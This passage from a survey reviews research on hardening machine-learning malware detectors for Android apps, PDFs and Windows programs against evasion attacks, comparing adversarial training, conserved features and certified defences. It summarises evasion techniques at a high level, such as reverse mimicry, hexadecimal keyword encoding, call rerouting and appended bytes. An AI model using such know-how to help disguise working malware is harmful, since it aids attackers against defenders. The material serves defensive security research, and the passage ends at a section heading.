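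A short feature list may seem to help partly because the models using it already resisted attacks better before hardening. Bostani and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the possible improvement training achieved. If an ordinary model detects 20% of attacked malware and the hardened version detects 60%, training has gained 40 of a possible 80 points, or half. Against the transplant attack, 12 of 20 JSMA-trained networks gained more than half of the possible improvement with DREBIN features, compared with 17 of 20 with RAMDA features.

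RAMDA's disadvantage is that it describes apps less well than DREBIN does. The ordinary neural network's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number, was 88.9% with DREBIN features and 82.8% with RAMDA. The linear classifier's score fell from 86.1% to 71.3%. The advice to prefer dense, low-dimensional features makes sense if attacks are common, but otherwise a defender may lose more than they gain.

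The effect of adversarial training also depends on the type of classifier. It barely reduced the neural network's performance on unaltered apps. For the linear classifier with DREBIN features, PGD training raised robust accuracy against transplants by 46.1% but lowered the F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6%. Training on the transplants themselves kept the F1 score at 85.1% but raised robust accuracy by only 9.7%. Bostani and colleagues advise against adversarial training for linear models unless the training attacks are weak or may change only a few features.

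Two practices from image research also proved unreliable. Mądry and colleagues recommend training on the worst change the attacker can find, but training on weaker JSMA examples produced more robust models than training on PGD examples in 120 of 240 comparisons. Image researchers also tend to treat the white-box attacker as the worst case, but PGD-trained neural networks with DREBIN features usually did worse against EvadeDroid, which has no access to the model's internals, than against the white-box transplant attack. The two attacks can make different edits to an app, and more effective edits can help an attacker more than additional information about the model.

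Bostani and colleagues used a fixed random seed instead of repeating each training run, so their results are reproducible but don't show how much they depend on chance. A decision tree trained with PGD on RAMDA features had a robust accuracy of 58.1% when training allowed 50 changes, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. The drop at 55 has no obvious explanation, so patterns across many models are better evidence than any single percentage.

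Producing one real altered app takes more than 200 seconds, so for the "realizable" training examples the experimenters worked out in advance how each available edit would change the feature list, then trained on the resulting lists. This cut the time to about one second per example, but one pass through the training data could still take 15 hours. PGD and JSMA need less than a tenth of a second per example.

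### Where the evaluations disagree

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), Berger, Dvir and colleagues found less value in training on attacks that edit only the feature list. They altered 40 malicious apps, added them to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. Then they measured how many of 100 other altered malicious apps it still detected.

Without retraining, DREBIN detected 42% of apps modified by an attack that hides their permission requests. Retraining on that attack raised detection to 88%, while retraining on two attacks that change only the feature list raised it to just 53% and 55%. The difference was smaller for an attack that encrypts text inside the code. DREBIN detected 80% of those apps before retraining and 92% after retraining on the real attack, compared with 78% and 85% after retraining on the two feature-list attacks. Many of the encrypted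 strings may never have been among DREBIN's features, which would explain why the attack had so little effect even before retraining.

Berger and colleagues' most striking result concerns MaMaDroid, a detector that examines how an app's code passes control from one part to another. An attack that rearranged the code reduced MaMaDroid's detection rate to zero. Retraining on that attack restored the rate to 96%, while list-only retraining left it at zero, which is the 96-point gap given in the paper's summary. For DREBIN, the gaps between the two kinds of retraining ranged from seven to 35 points.

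Both studies find that training a detector on one realistic attack can leave it poorly protected against another. When Berger and colleagues retrained a neural network on attacks that conceal text and function calls, its detection rate for apps with hidden permissions fell by seven percentage points. The studies disagree about list-only attacks, probably because their experiments differed. Berger and colleagues used random changes and a simple search, starting from 40 apps, while Bostani and colleagues used gradient attacks on half of the malware throughout training. The attacks they defended against also differed. Hiding a permission removes evidence of malice, whereas transplanting code adds evidence of harmlessness, so training against one doesn't necessarily prepare a detector for the other.

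*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) gives another reason why a defence may look strong. Attacks designed for images produce fractional values, but an app either has a feature or lacks it. If an attack raises a feature from 0 to 0.3, ordinary rounding returns it to 0. With the usual rounding methods, one attack borrowed from image research fooled an undefended neural network at most 49.45% of the time. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied the largest proposed changes one at a time until the network's classification changed, the same attack succeeded every time.

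They then designed an attack for lists of ones and zeros and tried it on eight detectors that use DREBIN features. The most robust in earlier tests was PAD-SMA, which pairs a malware detector with a second model that looks for signs of tampering. Fifteen gradient attacks had succeeded against it less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time, but only 3.32% when it ignored the second model. Testing only with an attacker unaware of that model would therefore have greatly overstated how robust the defence was.

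Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't build any altered apps, so 94.56% is not the share of working malware that would get through. Some of the successful feature lists may be impossible to turn into working apps. The result still undermines the earlier robustness figure, which also came from gradient attacks on the features. PAD-SMA also raised more false alarms. In its stricter setting, it flagged 10.43% of harmless apps, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network. Among 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, that would mean about 94 false alarms.

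The limit on how many changes an attacker can make affects all these comparisons. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, the attack on a network trained on a mixture of attacks succeeded 23.32% of the time with up to ten changes, 65.17% with up to 50, and 96.62% with no limit. Bostani and colleagues gave the attacker the same limit in testing as in training, which makes the comparison between defences fair. But their 63.6% against transplants applies to an attacker who stops after 50 features. Their threat model doesn't require the attacker to stop there, and evading Sec-SVM took Pierazzi and colleagues more than 50 features on average.

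A defence that doesn't depend on counting changes would avoid this problem. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss detectors whose score never falls when an app gains features, so adding harmless code to malware doesn't help it evade them. Gimenez and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier detector of this kind for Windows malware raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They leave open whether an attacker could instead add a small piece of malicious code to a harmless app, which would start with a low score.

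## PDF files: when training on abstract attacks protects against real ones

Studies of Android malware disagree about whether training a detector on altered feature lists protects it against altered apps. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this question in a more controlled way on PDF files. They retrained one version of each detector on altered feature lists and another on altered files that still worked as malware, then attacked both versions in the same way.

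A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another. Following these references from the document's root gives a tree in which each object has a path, like a file in nested folders. For example, /OpenAction/JS is the path of a script that runs when someone opens the document. Malicious PDFs typically use such a script to exploit a flaw in the PDF viewer.

Two of the four detectors use only this structure. SL2013 has 6,087 yes-or-no features, one for each common path. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings and has 961 features. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata such as the file size, the author's name and the number of times certain keywords occur. One version uses 135 such values as numbers, and the other records only whether each value is zero. All four are support vector machines, classifiers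 that draw a boundary between two classes in the feature space.

### An attack that checks its own results

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, the main test attack. EvadeML makes 48 variants of a malicious file by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, taking any new objects from harmless PDFs. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) opens it in Acrobat Reader to check whether it still tries to contact the same internet addresses. The working variants that score as least malicious go into the next round, for up to 20 rounds. The attacker needs the detector's scores but no knowledge of how it works.

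Xu and colleagues evaded both PDFRate and SL2013, the 6,087-path detector, with all 500 malicious files they tried. Tong and colleagues later found a bug that had supplied the wrong feature lists in the SL2013 test. With the bug fixed, SL2013 resisted the attack on 16% of their test files.

The 500 files are a narrow sample. Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 files from Contagio, a public malware archive, and kept only those that showed network activity in the sandbox, survived repackaging and triggered both detectors. Each of the 500 exploits one of two Acrobat Reader flaws, catalogued in 2007 and 2009. Tong and colleagues used 40 of these files for retraining with EvadeML and 100 others for testing, so the test malware closely resembled the training malware.

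### Retraining on lists and on files

The retraining loop resembles the one Berger and colleagues used for Android apps. Each round attacks malicious training examples, adds the altered versions to the training data and retrains the detector. The loop stops when the attack produces no new examples or after a fixed number of rounds.

Tong and colleagues ran this loop with EvadeML and with a feature-space attack, which edits only the list. The feature-space attack looks for the list x that minimises

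Q(x) = f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

Here x_M is the original malware's feature list, f is the detector's maliciousness score, and c is the squared l_2 distance between the original and modified lists. With yes-or-no features, c is the number of features changed. If λ is 0.005, a change is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The attack tries changing one randomly chosen feature at a time, keeps the changes that help, and restarts from several random points. Unlike a norm-bounded attack, it has no fixed limit on the number of changes, but each one adds to the penalty. Nothing in the formula requires that a working file could have the resulting list.

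The table gives each detector's evasion robustness, the share of the 100 test files for which EvadeML found no working variant that the detector missed. The third column of results uses a refinement explained below.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space retraining | Feature-space retraining, conserved features fixed | Retraining with EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
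| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 100% | not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Feature-space retraining helped the two structural detectors, but they still did much worse than the versions retrained with EvadeML. For PDFRate with numbers, feature-space retraining worked at least as well as retraining with EvadeML. The difference between 96% and 100% is only four files, but the gap between 62% and 96% is too large to be due to chance.

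PDFRate with yes-or-no features resisted EvadeML without retraining, likely because inserting objects affects these features less. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, adding harmless pages changed the file size and the counts of pages, fonts and other objects, and PDFRate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43. If the detector records only whether a file has any pages, adding ten more to a file that already has one does not change that feature.

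Feature-space retraining also made the detectors worse at judging ordinary files. Tong and colleagues measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. For PDFRate with numbers, the AUC was above 99.99% after retraining with EvadeML but slightly below 99% after feature-space retraining. Most of the drop was at low false alarm rates, which matter most for a detector that scans large numbers of harmless documents.

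### Features the attacker has to keep

A feature-space attack can make malware look harmless by deleting the script that makes it dangerous. A detector retrained on such examples learns to flag feature lists that may describe harmless files. Tong and colleagues try to prevent this by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. This adds one of the four constraints on real attacks, preserving behaviour, to an attack that otherwise ignores files.

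To find these features, the researchers delete the object at each path in a malicious file and run the result in the sandbox. If the deletion stops the malicious behaviour, they replace the original object with one from a harmless file and test again. A path counts as conserved for that file only if both changes stop the malicious behaviour.

The conserved features differ between files, so Tong and colleagues combine them into one list for each detector. They drop a path, and any paths that depend on it, if it is non-conserved in at least three times as many files as it is conserved in. This leaves eight features for SL2013 (including /OpenAction/JS and /Pages), seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. They do not define conserved features for numerical values.

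When a standard statistical method reduced SL2013 to eight features, only three of them were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features. Many features that separate malware from harmless files in a dataset merely reflect the habits of malware authors, such as leaving the author field empty, and are easy to change.

The refined attack minimises the same formula but cannot change the conserved features. Retraining with it raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also reduced performance on ordinary files less, with Hidost's AUC at about 99.8%, compared with just over 99% after plain feature-space retraining.

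*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* suggests a reason for the improvement. It compares the directions in which realistic and unrealistic attacks move an input, using a measure that is 1 when the directions are identical. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, where training on unrealistic attacks worked. For malware, where it failed, the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much smaller. Holding the conserved features constant rules out some directions a real attacker can't take, so the remaining changes are probably closer to a real attack.

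However, the choice of features to fix can matter a lot, and an engineer could not have predicted its effect here from the definition of conserved features. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, SL2013's robustness rose to 100%, but Hidost's was 53%, lower than with no features fixed.

A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack. But it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false alarm rate of 4%, so using those features alone is not a practical alternative.

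### When the real attack changes

Up to this point, the detectors retrained with EvadeML had an advantage because they were tested against the same attack. EvadeML also took its insertions from the same few harmless files in training and testing, so these detectors may partly have learned to recognise that material. Tong and colleagues then tried five other attacks, and the ranking largely reversed.

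MalGAN uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware. Most of the detectors retrained with EvadeML had 0% robustness against it, while all three detectors retrained with fixed conserved features reached 100%. MalGAN edits only feature lists, and the researchers did not build the corresponding files, but they count the attack as realizable because adding objects to a PDF is easy. However, MalGAN resembles the feature-space attack used in training, which may have helped the detectors trained on that attack.

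The other attacks used real files. An improved mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble selected harmless PDFs, usually evaded the EvadeML-trained version of numerical PDFRate but not the versions trained in feature space. Another attack wrote important keywords in an equivalent hexadecimal code that PDFRate's feature extractor didn't recognise. This reduced the robustness of numerical PDFRate retrained with EvadeML to 30%, while the version retrained in feature space stayed at 100%. The yes-or-no version with fixed conserved features stayed at 98%, although a detector using only those features fell to 0%. Retraining had evidently made the yes-or-no version rely on other features as well.

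Reverse mimicry puts malicious code into a harmless PDF. It defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors and also caused trouble for the structural detectors with fixed conserved features. Some of the injected scripts were at paths too rare to be among the features of SL2013 or Hidost, so retraining can't make those detectors use those paths.

Training on real attacks can still protect against new ones. In the text experiments in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, training on one synonym-replacement attack also protected against another. On a set of offensive tweets, it raised accuracy from about 12% to 43% against the attack used in training and from 18% to 45% against the other. Both text attacks make the same kind of edit, whereas the PDF attacks vary much more.

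### Proofs about branches of the document tree

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a proof of robustness instead of searching for attacks. They measure the distance between two PDFs by the number of subtrees that differ, where a subtree is a part of the PDF's tree directly below the root. Adding a thousand harmless pages is a distance of one, because they all go into the same subtree. The pages subtree alone has 1,195 yes-or-no features, so a proof about it covers 2 to the power of 1,195 possible combinations of values. Unlike a norm ball, this set includes very large changes that are easy for an attacker to make.

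A linear detector shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a malicious file has a score of 3, any score above 0 means "malicious", and inserting a subtree can switch on any combination of four features with weights of −1, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible score is 1.5, reached by switching on only the two features with negative weights, so this one calculation proves that the detector still flags the file under all 16 combinations.

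Chen and colleagues use a neural network, in which features can interact. Their method calculates a range of possible values for each unit and passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the ranges are too wide, the method can't prove that some safe files are safe. During training, they add the loss on the original file to the loss at the worst point in the calculated range.

The table shows the share of malicious test files that Chen and colleagues could prove would still be detected. The monotonic model is a set of decision trees whose score never falls when a file gains features. The detectors that Pierazzi and colleagues discuss have the same property.

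| Model | False alarms | Deleting from one subtree | Inserting into one subtree | Deleting from two subtrees | Inserting anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on one-subtree changes | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
| Proof-based training on one-subtree changes | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
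| The same, plus insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

The 0% for adversarial training on insertions into one subtree is only a lower bound. A gradient attack with the same limit left this model with 84.6% accuracy. The same attack left it with 94.7% when insertions were allowed anywhere. The larger set includes every insertion from the smaller one, so the attack missed changes that were available to it.

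Protection against larger changes came with more false alarms. The model trained to withstand insertions anywhere flagged 1.89% of harmless files, about 27 times the rate of the ordinary network. Its false alarm rate is still far below the 85% that Chen and colleagues report for an earlier attempt at adversarial retraining on Contagio.

The proofs cover insertions and deletions separately, but real attackers can combine them. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran attacks outside the proven limits. A strengthened version of EvadeML eventually got every file past the model trained on one-subtree changes, but needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. The monotonic model failed after at most ten changes when the attacker moved the malicious code elsewhere in the tree and deleted other objects. An attack designed for the last model in the table reduced its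 accuracy to 44% in three weeks and then stalled, though a better search might reduce the accuracy further.

Pierazzi and colleagues left open whether an attacker can get past a monotonic detector by adding malicious code to a harmless file. Reverse mimicry attacks do this, and at least for PDFs they often succeed. The monotonic model detected only 48.8% of 250 such files, the model trained to withstand insertions anywhere detected 50.8%, and the model trained only on one-subtree changes detected none. Chen and colleagues had proved properties only for files that started out malicious, so their proofs did not cover this attack.

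They also checked how many feature-space attacks still worked after conversion into real PDFs. With no limit on the changes, such attacks reduced the average accuracy of their neural networks to 0.62%. When the researchers built the corresponding PDFs and extracted the features again, average accuracy was 35.23%. It rose to 94.25% when they counted only evasions that still behaved maliciously. The attacks had often broken the malware, which is the problem conserved features are meant to address. A more careful conversion might have kept more of the files working.

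### The same detectors on newer files

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a trained model released by each group on Contagio and on a newer collection of about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 harmless files. The model from Tong and colleagues was a structural model with seven conserved features, and the one from Chen and colleagues was trained to withstand insertions anywhere.

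Both models still detected about 97% of the newer malware, but they raised many more false alarms. The share of harmless files flagged rose from 4.96% to 12.59% for Tong and colleagues' model and from 1.89% to 25.28% for Chen and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues attribute this to changes in ordinary PDFs since the models' training data was collected. The proofs don't cover harmless files, so a model can keep its guarantee while flagging too many of them to be usable.

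Both models detected slightly more than half of the reverse mimicry files, close to what Chen and colleagues had found. Tong and colleagues' model had 94% accuracy against a gradient attack on the feature list and 71% against a genetic search, while Chen and colleagues' model had 0% and 81%. Liu and colleagues did not turn the altered feature lists into files, so the 0% may largely reflect changes that would break the malware.

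Liu and colleagues also propose a detector that applies a language model to descriptions of a PDF's objects and their connections. Their most robust version detected every reverse-mimicry file and flagged 4.77% of the newer harmless files, but the language model's pre-training data included the newer collection, without its labels. A version pre-trained only on Contagio flagged 8.60% of the newer harmless files and detected 42% of the reverse-mimicry files, fewer than either of the older models did.

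## Windows programs: an image defence tested on malware

The PDF models raised many more false alarms once ordinary documents had changed, and detectors for Windows programs also have to handle changing files. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), attackers modify malware to change what it does and to evade detection. Concept drift is the growing mismatch between a detector's training data and the files it scans.

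In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked a detector designed to cope with drift. They used a standard attack from image research and an attack that produces working malware, then trained the detector against each. This directly tests whether an image defence carries over to malware.

The detector, AdvDA, turns a program into an image and classifies it with ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In the usual conversion, each byte of the program sets the brightness of one pixel. In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) originally designed AdvDA's training method for graphs of how control passes through a program, to stop detectors from relying on short-lived clues. For example, much of the older malware may consist mainly of instructions that reserve storage space, because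 its authors compressed or disguised the code. A network that learns this pattern can miss newer malware that lacks it.

AdvDA learns from many older files and a few newer ones. One part of the network reduces each image to 512 numbers, and a second part uses them to label the file as malicious or harmless. A third part, the discriminator, tries to tell from the same numbers whether the file is old or new. Training the first two parts minimises

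L(old files) + λ₁ L(new files) + λ₂ Ω

Here L is the classification loss, and Ω grows as the discriminator gets better at telling old files from new ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 0.5 and 0.02. If the discriminator can't tell the files apart, the 512 numbers contain little that is specific to one period, so what the network learned from old malware is more likely to apply to new malware.

The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the researchers retrained the detector with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on malware from the next month. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The 16,000 harmless programs had no dates, so the researchers couldn't test whether changes in ordinary software would cause false alarms, as they did with PDFs.

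### The two attacks

The first attack applies PGD to the image. The attacker knows the whole model and can change every pixel by up to two brightness steps, or up to eight in a stronger version. Eight is the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the second, MalGuise, which alters working programs. It reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that has no net effect. This changes the structure of the program's code but should leave its behaviour the same. MalGuise searches for a combination of these edits that lowers the detector's score, using no information about how the detector works, and adds at most 5% to the file's size.

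Ling and colleagues ran a random tenth of the successful files in a sandbox to check whether they still worked, comparing the system functions each program called before and after the changes. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they ran the original programs twice and set a limit on the difference between runs that 99.5% of them met. More than 91% of the altered files stayed within that limit.

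MalGuise evaded MalGraph 97.47% of the time and Magic 99.29% of the time. Both detectors examine a program's control flow. Against MalConv, which reads raw bytes and which Suciu and colleagues had attacked earlier, its success rate was 34.36% at first and rose to 97.76% when the researchers limited the added code to the kinds of instruction that had worked best. Its success rate against five antivirus products ranged from about 11% to 75%.

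### Each defence against both attacks

To defend AdvDA, Li, Akil and Bertino trained it further on attacked files instead of the originals. The PGD version adapts DART, a defence that other researchers had tested only on image classification. In each version, the three researchers attacked either only the new training files or both the old and new ones. The table gives attack success rates and the share of unaltered malware detected, averaged over the five monthly tests and three settings of the alarm threshold. The PGD training in the table allowed changes of two brightness steps.

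| Attacked files in training | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 8 steps | MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, new files | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

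Each kind of training helped only against its own attack. MalGuise succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the PGD-trained models, compared with 12.9% against the undefended model. These differences are small compared with the month-to-month variation. PGD training was also sensitive to the size of the attack. Training with eight-step changes reduced the eight-step attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then detected only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

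The model against which MalGuise had the lowest success rate is a poor choice in practice because it missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware and took 18.4 hours to update, even with 30 copies of the attack running in parallel. If the measured success rates applied to all the malware each model detects, the undefended detector would catch about 61% of malware altered by MalGuise. Training on attacked new files would raise this to 66%, while training on attacked old and new files would lower it to 30%.

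Those estimates are probably too high. To compare the nine versions of the detector fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all of them recognised, between 54 and 541 files per test. These tend to be the files that the detectors flag most confidently. Malware that they barely detect should be easier to disguise.

The drop to 31.3% may have come from replacing the original files instead of adding to them. When Ling and colleagues added MalGuise files to the training data for their three detectors, detection of unaltered malware hardly changed. MalGuise still succeeded 55.33% of the time against MalGraph, 83.10% against Magic and 50.68% against MalConv. AdvDA's 5.1% looks much better mainly because the undefended model was already hard to fool. Training on attacked new files prevented about 60% of the successful evasions, compared with about 43% for MalGraph.

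Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that AdvDA resists MalGuise because the edits affect only small parts of the image, and ResNet-18 has learned from photographs to rely on the overall structure. They confirmed that the attack worked by testing it on the same malware against MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. But they didn't test their explanation by, for instance, replacing ResNet-18 with another network.

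Other evidence on image-based detectors is mixed. In *Robustness of Image-based Malware Detection against Adversarial Attacks*, a Florida International University project, an image-based detector resisted most of the four byte-level attacks better than MalConv did. *A Comprehensive Study of Cross-domain Adversarial Robustness and Attack Transferability* (Daidone, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) found image-based malware models highly vulnerable, even to changes made to the program before it was converted to an image. The 13% figure is therefore better read as a result for one detector and one attack than as a property of malware images.

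### Pixel changes without a program

A change that is invisible in a photograph can break a program. On Intel processors, the instruction byte 116 makes a program jump to another place in its code if two values are equal, while 117 makes it jump if they are not. If each byte sets the brightness of one pixel, changing that pixel by a single step reverses the condition for the jump. PGD makes changes of this size or larger throughout the image.

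The researchers didn't turn the attacked images back into programs, so the 100% success rate doesn't measure how much working malware would evade the detector. An attacker normally submits a file, which the detector converts to an image. Because of the inverse mapping problem, there may be no working program that produces the altered image.

The changes allowed to PGD also leave out much of what a real attacker can do. Moving code or adding a block of instructions can change some pixels by far more than eight steps. A detector can therefore resist every small pixel change and still miss a rewritten program, which would explain why PGD training gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

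In the table, PGD training fails against MalGuise. This is good evidence that this image defence didn't carry over, because MalGuise produces real files and most of them keep working. MalGuise training also fails against PGD, but that matters only if real programs can reproduce enough of PGD's pixel changes.

The gap between 100% and 13% may also exist because the PGD attacker knew the whole model, while the MalGuise attacker saw only its scores. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this knowledge and how much comes from making impossible edits. It would help to test an attacker who knows the whole model but can make only feasible edits, and that attacker might well succeed more than 13% of the time. Parts of a Windows file can take almost any value, including bytes after the end of the program and in unused gaps inside it. Suciu and colleagues used gradients to choose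 bytes in both places when they attacked MalConv.

Li, Akil and Bertino advise choosing a defence according to the expected attack. They also propose running a PGD-trained and a MalGuise-trained detector together, and flagging a file if either one does. This would raise more false alarms, which can be a serious problem in malware detection. Until someone shows that the pixel attack can produce working malware, training on MalGuise versions of the new files seems the better use of resources.

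### One malicious file in a thousand

Most files that a malware detector scans are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless files it flags) can produce many false alarms. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a scan of 100,000 files covers 100 malicious files and 99,900 harmless ones.

In Ling and colleagues' tests, MalGraph detected 99.34% of malware when its threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 1%, and 92.78% when it was set for 0.1%. Among 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, the first setting would catch about 99 malicious files but also flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The second would catch about 93 malicious files and flag about 100 harmless ones, so about 48% of its alarms would be correct.

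The stricter setting also makes evasion easier. A detector reduces false alarms by requiring a higher score before it flags a file, so an attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far. The first version of MalGuise evaded MalConv 34.36% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 97.38% of the time at 0.1%. An attack success rate measured at one threshold may therefore be badly wrong for the same detector at another. The usual measure of robust accuracy for images has no threshold, because the classifier picks the most likely class.

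False alarms also rule out some obvious defences. Ling and colleagues wrote two rules to recognise traces of their own attack. The rule that caught more of the altered malware detected 96.91% of it, but also flagged 52.16% of harmless programs. Requiring both rules to match reduced false alarms to 2.95% of harmless programs, but also reduced detection to 67.75%. In the example above, that would still add about 2,950 false alarms to those from the main detector.

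The proposal to combine two AdvDA detectors has the same problem. If each flags 1% of harmless files, together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. In this example, the second detector could add as many as 999 false alarms per 100,000 files.

### Whether one altered program fools several detectors

MalGuise works against many detectors, but it searches for new edits each time, so its success is not evidence of attack transferability.

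In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how well attacks transferred between three very different detectors: MalConv, ssdeep and a random forest. The random forest, a collection of decision trees, used summary statistics about the file. Ssdeep computes a short code for a file, usually similar for similar files, and compares it with the codes of known files.

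Altering malware to fool MalConv reduced its detection rate from 80.11% to 38.23%. The same files had little effect on the other two detectors, lowering the random forest's rate from 77.07% to 73.82% and ssdeep's from 100% to 97.07%. Files altered to fool the random forest did not change MalConv's detection rate. Files altered to fool ssdeep transferred better, reducing the random forest's rate from 84.75% to 74.80%.

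Because ssdeep's database contained the original version of every test file, its result shows only that the altered files still resembled their originals. The experiment did not test whether ssdeep would recognise new malware.

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues found that attacks transferred even less between two copies of MalConv trained on different collections. At most two of 400 altered files fooled the second copy. They contrast this with earlier image research, in which pictures altered in a single step often fooled other models. Their attack also used a single step, and they left stronger attacks for later work. Neither study attacked images for comparison, so the evidence for a difference between the two domains comes from separate experiments with different methods.

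Low transferability is a reason to let several detectors vote. Salman and colleagues tried this on 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs. A majority vote detected 94.39% of the unaltered malware, 76.40% of the files altered to fool MalConv and 54.29% of those altered to fool ssdeep. Alone, MalConv detected 39.77% of the files altered to fool it, and ssdeep detected 10.40%. The vote still missed many altered files, and the researchers attribute much of this weakness to the random forest's poor performance on this sample.

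The vote wrongly flagged one of the 101 unaltered harmless programs. That sample is too small to show whether the false-positive rate would be low enough for practical use. An attacker who can query the whole group may not need attacks that transfer between its members, because they can use the combined verdict to guide their search.

### Why a better-trained model was easier to fool

When Suciu and colleagues trained MalConv on more programs, their attack, which appends bytes to a program, succeeded more often, even though the detector became more accurate. Its accuracy was 73% with the smallest training set and 89% with the largest.

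The researchers' explanation is that the model trained on little data had learned poorly, so its gradient was of little use to a one-step attack, which depends heavily on the gradient. The better model's gradient was more informative, and MalConv's design also helped the attack succeed. MalConv divides a file into blocks of 500 bytes and bases its decision on at most 128 of them, wherever they are in the file, so enough well-chosen bytes at the end can displace the evidence from the original program.

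Another attack reversed the order. It copied 10,000 bytes from harmless programs to the end of the malware, and worked 9% of the time against the model trained on the small collection but only 1% against the one trained on the largest. The small collection probably led that model to associate particular byte sequences with harmless programs. A test on a small collection can therefore make a detector look either more or less robust than a production version would be. Suciu and colleagues published these results in 2018 and tested only MalConv, so the percentages are weak evidence about current detectors.

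### Training only on changes an attacker can make

In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues tried to harden a model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened and the system functions it used. The researchers listed the changes an attacker could make without breaking the malware. The attacker can add any kind of entry to the report and replace most kinds, such as file names, but can't replace system functions or remove anything.

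They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards sequences of actions that succeed. The agent altered malware reports until the model labelled them harmless or it ran out of changes. The researchers retrained the model on the original and altered reports, and repeated the process 15 times. For the final test, they trained a new agent from scratch because the old one might have repeated changes the model had already learned to recognise.

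With up to 1,000 changes per report, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model, 72.2% after gradient-based adversarial training and 0% after training on feasible changes. With up to 2,000 changes, the rates were 80.2%, 71.8% and 1.6% respectively. Gradient-based training probably failed because it used many changes that the agent couldn't make or had no use for. Accuracy on unaltered reports was about 99% throughout, so training on feasible changes avoided the loss of detection that occurred with AdvDA when attacked files replaced the originals.

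Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model resists evasion with probability p exactly when the best possible agent succeeds with probability 1 − p. This follows almost directly from how they define the agent's reward. The proof can't show that the agent they trained was the best possible, so the 0% result, like a failed PGD attack, doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

The test agent also had the same list of permitted changes as the agent used in training, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who finds another kind of edit. The malware ran without an internet connection, and all of it came from three families, in data collected no later than 2020. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the protection would last as new families appear.

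The agent edited reports instead of programs, which took about 45 hours. The researchers estimated that altering and running a real program at every step would take about seven years on their equipment. They checked by hand on a few programs that the changes were possible. A defender can take this shortcut because training needs only reports that a working program could have produced, but an attacker has to build the program.

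## Certificates: randomized smoothing moved from pixels to bytes

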